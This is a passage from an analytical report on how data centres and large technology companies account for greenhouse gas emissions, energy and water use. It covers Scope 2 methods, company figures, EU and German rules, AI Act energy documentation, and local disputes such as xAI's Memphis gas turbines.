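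ISO 14064-1, the standard for an organisation's greenhouse gas accounts, requires the location-based figure and lets a company report a market-based one alongside it. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires both where companies can buy the electricity contracts used to calculate the market-based figure, but a company may choose either for its targets. Large technology companies generally choose the market-based figure.

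In the extreme case, Meta's Scope 2 emissions for 2024 were 5,967,348 tonnes by the location-based method and 1,358 tonnes by the market-based method. Meta reports location-based emissions of about 420 g per kilowatt-hour for its data centre in Sarpy County, Nebraska, and about 11 g for the one in Luleå, Sweden, but zero market-based emissions for both. Moving work from Nebraska to Sweden would cut location-based emissions by 97% for each kilowatt-hour moved and leave market-based emissions unchanged.

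There is a good argument for the market-based method. A company that signs a 15-year contract for a new wind farm's output may make it possible to build the farm, and the location-based method gives the company no particular credit for this. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) counts more than 12 GW of new clean-energy contracts signed in 2025. Buying a certificate from a wind farm that has been running for years probably changes very little, yet it can reduce reported emissions by the same amount as a long-term contract for a new one.

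A company's reported emissions can depend heavily on the cheaper sort of purchase, as Microsoft's accounts show. According to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), the company stopped using certificates bought separately from the electricity under short-term agreements in February 2025. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions rose more than tenfold, from 0.26 million tonnes in the year to June 2024 to 2.71 million the year after, while its location-based emissions rose by only 21%. According to Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), the change in purchasing will bring more long-term benefits, which is plausible if the money goes to new power plants. However, the earlier near-zero figure had evidently depended mostly on certificates that Microsoft no longer considers worth buying.

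Outside Europe, two companies may also claim the same clean electricity. If one company buys a wind farm's certificates, everyone else on that grid should calculate market-based emissions from the remaining electricity, called the residual mix. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google's parent company, Alphabet, includes Alphabet's warning that comprehensive residual mix figures exist only for Europe, which "may result in double counting between electricity consumers".

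Gas plants built next to data centres complicate both methods. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that about 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is to have on-site generation, nearly three quarters of it powered by gas. A grid average would leave out these plants' emissions. If the operator owns the plant, the emissions normally belong in its Scope 1. If another company owns it, there is no settled convention for assigning them to the customers whose AI models run there.

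### The Scope 2 revision

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed stricter rules for the market-based method in October 2025. A company would have to match its electricity use with clean power generated in the same hour, on a grid that could deliver it to the company. If the campus's wind certificates covered only 60% of its use hour by hour, it would have to add about 168,000 of its 420,000 tonnes of emissions back to its accounts.

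Google has begun to buy certificates that record the hour of generation. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, an account of the company's 2026 report, describes the change to the Scope 2 rules as still a proposal. Under the Protocol's timetable, the final text was due in 2027. Until the change takes effect, companies can go on matching certificates to their electricity use over a whole year.

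The new rules could make a large difference even to a company that buys a lot of clean power. Over 2025 as a whole, Google matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy. But its share of carbon-free energy, calculated hour by hour and grid by grid, stayed close to its 2024 level of 66%, according to ESG Dive. S&P Global (2026) puts the share at only 13% for Google's data centres in Asia-Pacific, where land for wind and solar farms is scarce.

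ISO and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol announced in September 2025 that they would combine their greenhouse gas standards into a jointly branded set, including the ISO 14064 family and the Protocol's rules for Scopes 2 and 3. This should eventually end the differences between ISO 14064-1 and the Protocol and bring the Scope 2 rules closer to the ISO 14000 series.

### What the four largest companies report

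The table gives emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the last column replaces market-based Scope 2 emissions with location-based ones and leaves the other scopes as reported.

| Company and period | Scope 2, market-based | Scope 2, location-based | All scopes, market-based | All scopes, location-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet), 2025 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
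| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 21.1 | 30.4 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 80.8 | 98.9 |
| Meta, 2024 | 0.001 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| Meta, 2025 | – | – | 11.9 | 21.7 |

Amazon's Scope 2 figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the company, which gives the location-based figure only in a footnote. Amazon's total emissions of 80.8 million tonnes, reported in McDonnell's *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (2026), include those from delivery vans, aircraft and warehouses. According to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*, the company does not publish separate emissions for AWS, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the total comes from data centres.

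The totals also depend on smaller choices. *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026) puts Microsoft's emissions at 20 million tonnes, using the company's own criteria, which deduct items such as sustainable fuel certificates. The total was 21.1 million tonnes, up 27%, under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rules. Accountants have reviewed many of the figures for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but such a review gives much less assurance than a full examination.

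The four companies' latest reports show total emissions up 16% at Amazon, 18% at Google, 25% at Microsoft (by its own criteria) and 45% at Meta. Much of the increase comes from construction and hardware, and improving PUE would not reduce those emissions. Meta's emissions from capital goods, including servers and buildings, rose by 58%.

Efficiency was good or improving over the same period. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* reports Google's claim that its data centres use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. If the average PUE is 1.56, as Pagulayan and Calderon report, Google's would be about 1.10. But Google's data-centre electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, and Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports record levels of electricity use, water use and emissions. Axios' *Microsoft's AI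 boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that Microsoft had improved a main measure of water efficiency by 25% since 2022, but the company's data sheet shows that its total water consumption rose by 53% between the 2022 and 2025 financial years.

Google's 2% cut in operational emissions is the best result here for supporters of voluntary action, because it came in a year of record growth. But the figure is market-based. Alphabet's contracts reduce its Scope 2 emissions from 11.7 to 0.8 million tonnes in North America, but only from 2.2 to 1.9 million in Asia-Pacific. The cut also excludes Scope 3, which accounts for most of the company's market-based total.

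Whether a company's use of resources per dollar of revenue appears to improve can depend on what it measures. Microsoft's emissions per million dollars of revenue fell from 91 tonnes in the 2020 financial year to 75 in 2025, while its electricity use per million dollars rose from 75 to 131 MWh. An environmental manager who wanted an objective the company could meet would choose the emissions measure.

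The companies' own data also cast doubt on some of their critics' figures. Borenstein and McDermott report that Climate Action Against Disinformation, a campaign group, says the biggest technology companies' electricity use rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025. Microsoft's rose by 104% between the 2022 and 2025 financial years. Meta's rose by about 116%, if its reported 35% increase in 2025 is added to its earlier figures.

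Harder reports that the utility Entergy plans to build seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, with a total capacity of more than 5,200 MW, to serve Meta's data centres. If the units ran at 60% of capacity and emitted 400 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 11 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as Meta's whole market-based footprint in 2025.

### National and global totals

Company reports do not show how much data centres emit in total, so researchers have estimated their emissions from lists of facilities. In a study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, a Harvard-led team estimated that 403 of the largest US data centres used about 82 TWh of electricity, more than half of it from fossil fuels, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between May 2024 and April 2025.

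The team compiled information on each facility, estimated its electricity use and power sources, and calculated the emissions attributable to it. The estimates depend heavily on the assumed load, because companies rarely publish how hard each site runs. An earlier version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), gives the facilities' average capacity as 40 MW. At that size, 82 TWh would mean they drew about 58% of their capacity on average.

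The emissions estimate fell by half before publication, from more than 52 million tonnes. The draft also found that the data centres' electricity was 52% more carbon-intensive than the US average of 369 g per kilowatt-hour, but the published totals imply about 313 g, which is below average. Most of the drop in emissions must come from a change in how the researchers assigned power plants to data centres, since the electricity estimate changed much less. The draft is therefore no longer good evidence that data centres use unusually dirty power.

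The published figure is unlikely to be a large overestimate. Alphabet and Microsoft report 17.9 million tonnes of location-based Scope 2 emissions for North America, and Meta's own US data centres add 4.5 million for 2024. That leaves only about 3 million tonnes of the published figure for Amazon and all other companies. The comparison is rough because the companies' figures include offices and smaller or leased sites, and Alphabet's cover a later period of rapid growth.

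*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* covers about 2,800 American data centres, so its total is much larger, at roughly 250 TWh in 2025, or 5% to 6% of US generation. It estimates that the resulting air pollution and greenhouse gases cause about $25 billion in damage. This works out at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same as the assumed price of the invented campus's electricity, so by this estimate the campus would pay about half of what its electricity costs society.

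The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and projects about 945 TWh for 2030. Two later estimates are consistent with this growth. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* gives at least 485 TWh for 2025, and a UN University study described in *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) projects 935 TWh and 399 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2030. Öko-Institut gives its figure as about 4% of global electricity consumption, but this must be a mistake, since in the UN study nearly twice as much electricity is just under 3% of the total.

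These are figures for all data centres, which also handle video, storage and ordinary business software. None of them isolates AI.

### Whether AI saves more than it emits

Google makes two claims about emissions savings that are easy to confuse. It says nine of its products helped others cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. Separately, it says it avoided 58 million tonnes in its own operations and supply chain.

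The 58 million tonnes are the difference between Google's actual emissions and those in a scenario where it took no action, so the figure grows with the company. By the same logic, the operator that went from 100 to 300 MW of computing could say it had avoided 60 MW, although its power use had risen by 220 MW. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* adds that the avoided emissions were seven times the company's 2019 footprint, which is possible only because Google has grown so much since then.

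The 41 million tonnes are closer to the savings elsewhere that supporters of voluntary action rely on. They exceed Google's whole footprint, which is 18.8 or 31.2 million tonnes depending on the method. The nine products include Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, traffic-light timing, and a tool that helps aircraft avoid forming contrails. Google estimates the savings from each product and adds them up.

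Each estimate needs an assumption about what people would have done without the product. Suppose a map service suggests a more efficient route on a billion trips that would each have emitted 2 kg, and the route cuts emissions by 5%. The saving is 100,000 tonnes. If 40% of the drivers would have taken that route anyway, the saving falls to 60,000 tonnes. If easier journeys also lead people to drive 2% more, the extra driving adds 40,000 tonnes and leaves a saving of 20,000. Together, these assumptions reduce the claimed saving by four fifths, though none of them is extreme.

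A sum of the savings from nine helpful products also omits any products that raise emissions, for example by selling more flights or helping an oil company find more oil. Several companies can claim the same saving. When a household uses Google's solar data to install panels, Google, the panel maker and the installer could each count the whole reduction. Greenhouse gas inventories rightly exclude such savings, and Google reports its 41 million tonnes separately from its emissions.

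Global estimates are larger and more conditional. The 6% to 9% reduction that Gore attributed to Nicholas Stern seems to come from a 2025 paper by Stern and colleagues, *Green and intelligent*. *Green and intelligent* estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 through changes in power, food and road transport. Gore gave the date as 2030. Much of the estimated cut depends on AI speeding up the adoption of products such as electric cars and meat substitutes, but their adoption also depends on prices, policy and taste.

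The International Energy Agency made a more cautious estimate in *Energy and AI*. If existing AI applications spread widely through industry, transport and buildings, they could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or roughly 5% of energy-related emissions. That is several times what the agency expects data centres to emit. But the estimate assumes that companies overcome obstacles to using these tools, such as missing data and skills, and the agency saw no momentum at the time that would ensure this. Rebound effects could also cancel part of the saving.

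AI may eventually save more emissions than it produces, but nobody has shown that it already does. Even if it does, the savings would not justify every new data centre. Many of the applications behind these estimates, such as controlling a building's heating or detecting methane leaks, can run on fairly small specialised models. Most of the computing companies are now adding is for large general-purpose models, whose contribution to such savings is much harder to establish. An operator who wants to count savings elsewhere against a new campus's emissions would need to show that those savings depend on the campus.

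## Where law makes the standards binding or sets limits of its own

The limits in an ISO 14001 system last only as long as a company's managers keep them, unless something outside the company fixes them. A voluntary standard can gain legal force by three main routes:

- A statute can require companies to run a management system and have it certified.
- A regulation can adopt a measuring method from a standard, so that everyone who reports a figure calculates it the same way.
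- A permit, subsidy or public contract can depend on a certificate.

ITU and the World Bank's *Green data centers* (2023), a guide for officials, encourages governments to set minimum standards for the digital services they buy. Its examples of national policy include a French subsidy for ISO certification.

None of these routes changes what the standard requires. If a permit required the invented campus to hold an ISO 14001 certificate, the company could still choose its weak PUE objective. Other laws set most of the limits on what a data centre may burn, draw or emit.

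### The European duty to run a management system

The 2023 version of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires any enterprise that has used more than 85 terajoules of energy a year, averaged over three years, to run an energy management system certified by an independent body. That threshold equals 23.6 GWh a year, or a constant load of about 2.7 MW. The invented campus uses about 45 times as much.

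The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2002* (2024) advises governments applying the duty to count the energy use of linked companies across the EU together. A company therefore could not stay under the threshold by giving each building its own subsidiary. Companies already above the threshold have until 11 October 2027 to put an energy management system in place, according to Mondaq's *Energy management systems and energy audits*, though the Commission's guidance gives 10 October in one passage. The directive sets no clear date for certification, so unless national law says otherwise, a company could have its system in place by the deadline and get it certified later.

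An ISO 14001 certificate would not normally be enough to satisfy the directive. The Commission names ISO 50001 as the most relevant standard, and accepts an environmental management system only if it includes an energy audit that meets the directive's criteria. The company must have an energy efficiency objective, a plan to reach it and measurements of actual consumption, but it does not have to reduce its total energy use.

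Under the directive, companies that use between 10 and 85 terajoules and have no energy management system must commission an energy audit. They must then publish an action plan in their annual report, along with the share of the audit's recommendations they have carried out. Companies with a certified system are exempt, so a 1 MW server site may have to publish more about its energy savings than a 100 MW campus.

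Large data centres have a second duty because of their backup generators. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive covers sites whose combustion equipment can take in 50 MW or more of fuel energy. Generators able to supply the campus's 120 MW would take in about 300 MW at 40% efficiency. A 2024 revision of the directive requires each covered site to have an environmental management system, a requirement much closer to ISO 14001 than the energy duty is.

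In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the requirement. A company could prepare one system for all its sites in a member state, and would no longer need to include an inventory and risk assessment of the chemicals it uses. The deadline would move to 1 July 2030, according to Publyon's *The EU Environmental Omnibus*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Latest EU ‘Omnibus’ covers environment* reports that the same package would speed up permits for "strategic digital projects", so some data centres could get both faster approval and lighter management duties.

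Some industry groups joined civil-society organisations in objecting to weaker management-system rules. Their joint statement, published by EEB (2026), a federation of environmental groups, called the 2024 compromise "sufficiently balanced". The Council of the European Union reminded governments in a paper that they still had to write the 2024 rules into national law by July 2026, because the outcome of the negotiations was not yet known.

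### What EMAS adds to ISO 14001

EMAS, the EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, is voluntary, but it gives outsiders far more to check than an ISO 14001 certificate does. An organisation first reviews its environmental impacts and legal position, then builds a system that meets all the requirements of ISO 14001 and the scheme's additional ones. It also writes an environmental statement for the public.

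An independent verifier, accredited or licensed by a national body, checks both the system and the figures in the statement. The organisation then applies to a public authority for registration. That authority asks, among other things, whether regulators have evidence that the applicant is breaking environmental law. It can later suspend or delete the registration if such evidence appears.

The statement must give core indicators for energy, materials, water, waste, land use and emissions where these are relevant. Each indicator consists of the annual total, a measure of the organisation's size or output, and the total divided by that measure. If the invented campus expanded while improving its PUE, its neighbours could read in the statement how much its total electricity use had risen.

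Companies still choose their own targets under EMAS, and few organisations want the extra scrutiny. About 4,000 are registered, compared with more than 670,000 ISO 14001 certificates worldwide.

### What data centres must report, and the proposed label

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report to a European database by 15 May each year. They must measure PUE, water use, reused heat and renewable energy using the methods in the European standard series EN 50600-4 or equivalent ones. That series is the European counterpart of ISO/IEC 30134, so measures that began as voluntary industry indicators are now part of EU law.

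Operators must report totals as well as ratios, including all the energy and water a site uses and, separately, the energy from its backup generators. A regulator could therefore see the growth that the campus's PUE does not show. Operators must also keep records of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years. However, the required data do not separate AI from other computing, and a site can raise its renewable share by buying certificates.

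The Commission and national governments must keep each site's figures in the database confidential as commercial information, and publish only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The largest size category starts at 10 MW, so its average would mix a 12 MW building with the 100 MW campus. The underlying directive, however, requires operators to publish information about their own sites, except trade secrets.

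This should change with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (21 September 2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* describes the revised draft of July 2026 as setting up a mandatory rating with an electronic label. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

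Accounts differ on whether the Commission "adopted" or "proposed" the scheme because the Commission adopts the text of an EU delegated regulation first, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have time to object. DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* gives this period as two months, so it would have ended in late November 2026 unless either institution asked for an extension.

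The label grades data centres without requiring any of them to improve. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, gives an A for energy efficiency for a PUE of up to 1.15, a B for up to 1.25 and a C for up to 1.35. The final thresholds may differ. On the draft scale, the campus would get a B and keep it however much computing it added. PUE does not measure how efficient the servers are, and Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the draft because it "does not address IT infrastructure efficiency".

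The EU may later set actual limits. The European Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards for data centres until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study began in early 2026 and is due to run for 24 months, so the Commission may have to propose limits before it ends.

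### Germany's limits on PUE and waste heat

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 already sets limits. It set the general threshold for requiring a management system at 7.5 GWh of energy use a year, about a third of the EU's, and added stricter rules for data centres with a connection of 300 kW or more. Their operators had to have an energy or environmental management system by July 2025. From January 2026, systems at sites of 1 MW or more also needed outside certification or validation. ISO 50001 and EMAS satisfy the act, but ISO 14001 alone does not.

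The act also regulates the buildings themselves:

| When the data centre opens | PUE | Share of energy to be reused |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | At most 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030 | None |
| July 2026 to June 2027 | At most 1.2 within two years of opening | 10% |
| July 2027 to June 2028 | At most 1.2 within two years of opening | 15% |
| From July 2028 | At most 1.2 within two years of opening | 20% |

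If the invented campus opened in Germany in late 2028, it would just meet the PUE limit and would have to pass on about 210 GWh a year, mostly as heat for other buildings, which could replace a good deal of gas heating. The Brussels Times reports that reusing about half of the waste heat from Europe's data centres would match the heating demand of some 4 million households. But low-temperature heat is useful only if somebody nearby can take it. The act makes exceptions, for example where the operator of a nearby heat network turns down a fair offer.

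These limits are rates, so the campus could triple its computing load and still comply if it reused more heat. From 2027, the act also requires data centres to match all the electricity they use over a year with renewable power, which they can do with certificates. Fines under the act go up to €100,000, about 0.1% of the campus's annual electricity bill.

Germany's PUE limits may change, because the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the act back to what EU law requires, and EU law does not yet limit PUE. A company designing a German site therefore cannot be sure which rules will apply when the site opens.

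### Energy figures under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to the developer of a model, whoever owns the data centre. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers of general-purpose AI models must document the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If they do not know it, they can estimate it from the computing resources used. The duty took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

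A provider gives this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority only when asked, and the recipient must protect the provider's trade secrets. The separate list of information for companies that build on a model does not include energy. The duty therefore does not give customers energy figures for choosing between models, which was one of the uses Fernandez and colleagues had in mind for such figures. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk.

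The act also does not specify exactly what to count. The documentation form in the Commission's 2025 code of practice has a field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. For the 1,000-server training run in the earlier example, a developer could enter 8,640 MWh, or 7,200 MWh if it left out cooling and other overhead. Neither figure would include failed runs or early experiments. The Commission has the power to set a common method and could draw on ISO 14044 or a future product category rule.

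In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would not change the energy item in Annex XI.

### Permits, grid connections, pauses and lawsuits

Local and national authorities have powers that certification bodies lack, such as refusing to let a site open. Their decisions usually concern one place and one resource, and often change a project rather than end it.

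In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, a desert city in Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data-centre project that would have used city water. The developer continued the project outside the city with a cooling design that evaporates far less water but is likely to need more electricity. Under an ISO 14001 system, the company would have had to consider both effects, but the council's vote gave priority to saving water.

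Grid rules can go further, because a data centre cannot run without power. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new ones must provide generation or storage to match their demand. They must also meet 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable electricity from within the country. For the invented campus, that would mean about 840 GWh a year from new Irish wind or solar farms, which is much harder than buying certificates. The generation requirement could also lead operators to build gas plants. In Texas, a 2025 law lets the grid operator have large new users cut off in an emergency, which limits their electricity use for a few hours but does not cap their annual use.

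Some local governments have stopped taking applications for data centres. DCD reported on 18 September 2026 that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new applications. The vote is a change of attitude in the county with the world's largest concentration of data centres. But the pause doesn't affect sites already running there, and developers can apply in other counties.

Courts can undo an approval or make an operator pay for harm. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for dozens of data centres, because the county had not given proper public notice. A lawsuit can therefore stop a very large project over a local government's procedural mistake, which no environmental manager could have addressed.

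Residents sued Microsoft in late July 2026 over noise from its Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which began operating that June (Freedman, 2026, *Microsoft noise lawsuit is latest in legal wave hitting data center operations*). They say that the site emits a low hum that "A-weighted" sound meters do not detect, and that Microsoft owes them millions. Noise rules commonly use A-weighting, which adjusts readings for the ear's lower sensitivity to low frequencies.

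The case shows a weakness in letting a company choose how it measures an impact. Under ISO 14001, Microsoft could have measured noise with A-weighted meters, found every reading within the limits and recorded no problem. Repeated complaints should have made it reassess the noise, but the standard would not have entitled the residents to quieter fans or compensation, both of which a court can order if they prove their case.

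### The gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site

The best-known dispute over on-site power concerns Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in South Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without an air permit. Local officials held that turbines staying less than 364 days did not need one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site, argued that federal clean-air law allowed no such exemption for turbines of this kind.

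The two sides also disagreed about the number of turbines. The law centre counted 35 from the air in spring 2025, with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, but thermal images the centre had commissioned showed 33 giving off heat. In June 2025 the civil-rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July, and opponents appealed.

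If xAI had run an ISO 14001 system covering the site, it would have had to list the turbines' exhaust as an environmental aspect. It could hardly have called the exhaust insignificant, because the turbines were a main source of power and were close to people's homes. It would also have needed maintenance records, operating limits and a plan for communicating with outsiders.

xAI would also have had to determine which air-pollution rules applied and check that it was meeting them. The system would have helped least with this. xAI could have recorded the 364-day exemption, noted that the county agreed, and shown an auditor a log of when each turbine arrived. A good auditor would have asked who had checked the federal rules. But certification auditors do not settle disputed points of law, and most would probably have accepted the regulator's reading. EMAS might not have caught the problem either,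 because the authority consulted about breaches would have been one that saw none.

A careful company whose lawyers had warned that the exemption was doubtful might still have applied for a permit earlier or fitted pollution controls from the start. The standard would have prompted it to consider how to address that risk, but left it free to take the risk.

The permit limited turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW to 87 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 36 milligrams per kilowatt-hour if they ran at full output all year. The law centre had estimated that the 35 turbines could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons a year, or roughly 300 to 490 milligrams per kilowatt-hour on the same basis. That estimate comes from a party to the dispute and assumes heavy use, but the gap is large enough to show why opponents wanted a permit with enforceable limits. The permit came about a year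 after the turbines. Air-pollution law protected the neighbours only once somebody applied it, which took campaigners, aerial photographs and the threat of a lawsuit.

### China and Singapore

China has more than half of the world's ISO 14001 certificates, but its government regulates data centres by other means. A mandatory national standard sets a maximum PUE of 1.5. A 2024 action plan called for new large data centres to reach 1.25 by the end of 2025, or 1.2 in state-designated computing hubs. New sites in those hubs were also to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. Officials can enforce such requirements before construction because large projects have to pass an energy review. Like the German limits, a maximum PUE does not restrict the amount of computing.

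Singapore limits how much data-centre capacity can be built. It has little land and few renewable energy sources, and it stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022. It then invited companies to compete for a fixed amount of capacity, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four bidders, including Microsoft and Equinix. Applicants needed a PUE of 1.3 or better and the top grade in a national green-building scheme. Certification was therefore one condition for receiving capacity, but the government set the total. The invented campus, at 120 MW, would have needed more than the entire round awarded.

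Much of the demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. Its grid burns much more coal than Singapore's. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of that investment anyway, but Singapore's strict limit seems to have moved part of the growth to a place where each kilowatt-hour causes more emissions, as opponents of such limits predict.

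### The industry's objections to limits

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, raised that risk as soon as the Commission adopted its label. It warned that the scheme "risks pushing data centre investment outside the EU" (Peters, 2026, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). This is hard to believe of a label alone, because reporting a few figures costs very little compared with building a data centre. The warning would be more plausible for strict minimum standards, at least for training, which companies can do almost anywhere. Services that need a fast response, or that have to keep data in Europe, are harder to move.

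CCIA Europe also considers it unfair to apply the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain. Cooling takes more energy in hot places, and the Commission's accompanying document puts PUE in the context of local weather without changing the grade. But climate is only one influence on PUE, and based on 2025 averages, Amazon's sites in Spain would get an A on the March scale while its Frankfurt sites would get a B. A customer who wants to know how much energy a building uses also has reason to prefer an unadjusted grade, since a kilowatt-hour used for cooling in Seville causes the same emissions as any other from that grid.

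The objection about water is stronger, because an operator could improve its water grade by switching to cooling that uses more electricity. The draft grades energy and water separately, which at least lets a reader see the trade-off. A minimum standard for both would be harder to design because it would need to allow more evaporation where water is plentiful than in a dry river basin, as a local water permit can.

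Peters also reports complaints about the scheme's new "Low-Emission Energy Factor", which recognises renewables and nuclear power. CCIA Europe says the factor leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and electricity from batteries, and departs from international standards. The complaint about geothermal energy is puzzling, because EU law generally counts it as renewable. The complaint about standards is stronger, because operators already calculate a renewable energy factor under EN 50600-4-3, and a second, similar measure will make European figures harder to compare with those from elsewhere.

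Agreement among governments could reduce the incentive to move, since a company gains little by leaving if the same rules apply elsewhere. The Antalya pledge from the COP31 climate talks is the closest thing to such an agreement so far. According to Borenstein and McDermott, it calls for AI systems to be designed and managed using environmental standards, for companies to reuse or recycle hardware, and for the environmental impacts of data centres to be assessed and shared. The pledge is voluntary, but a government that signed could make its terms binding by writing them into permits and public contracts, or by requiring operators to publish site-level figures that the EU's database still keeps confidential.
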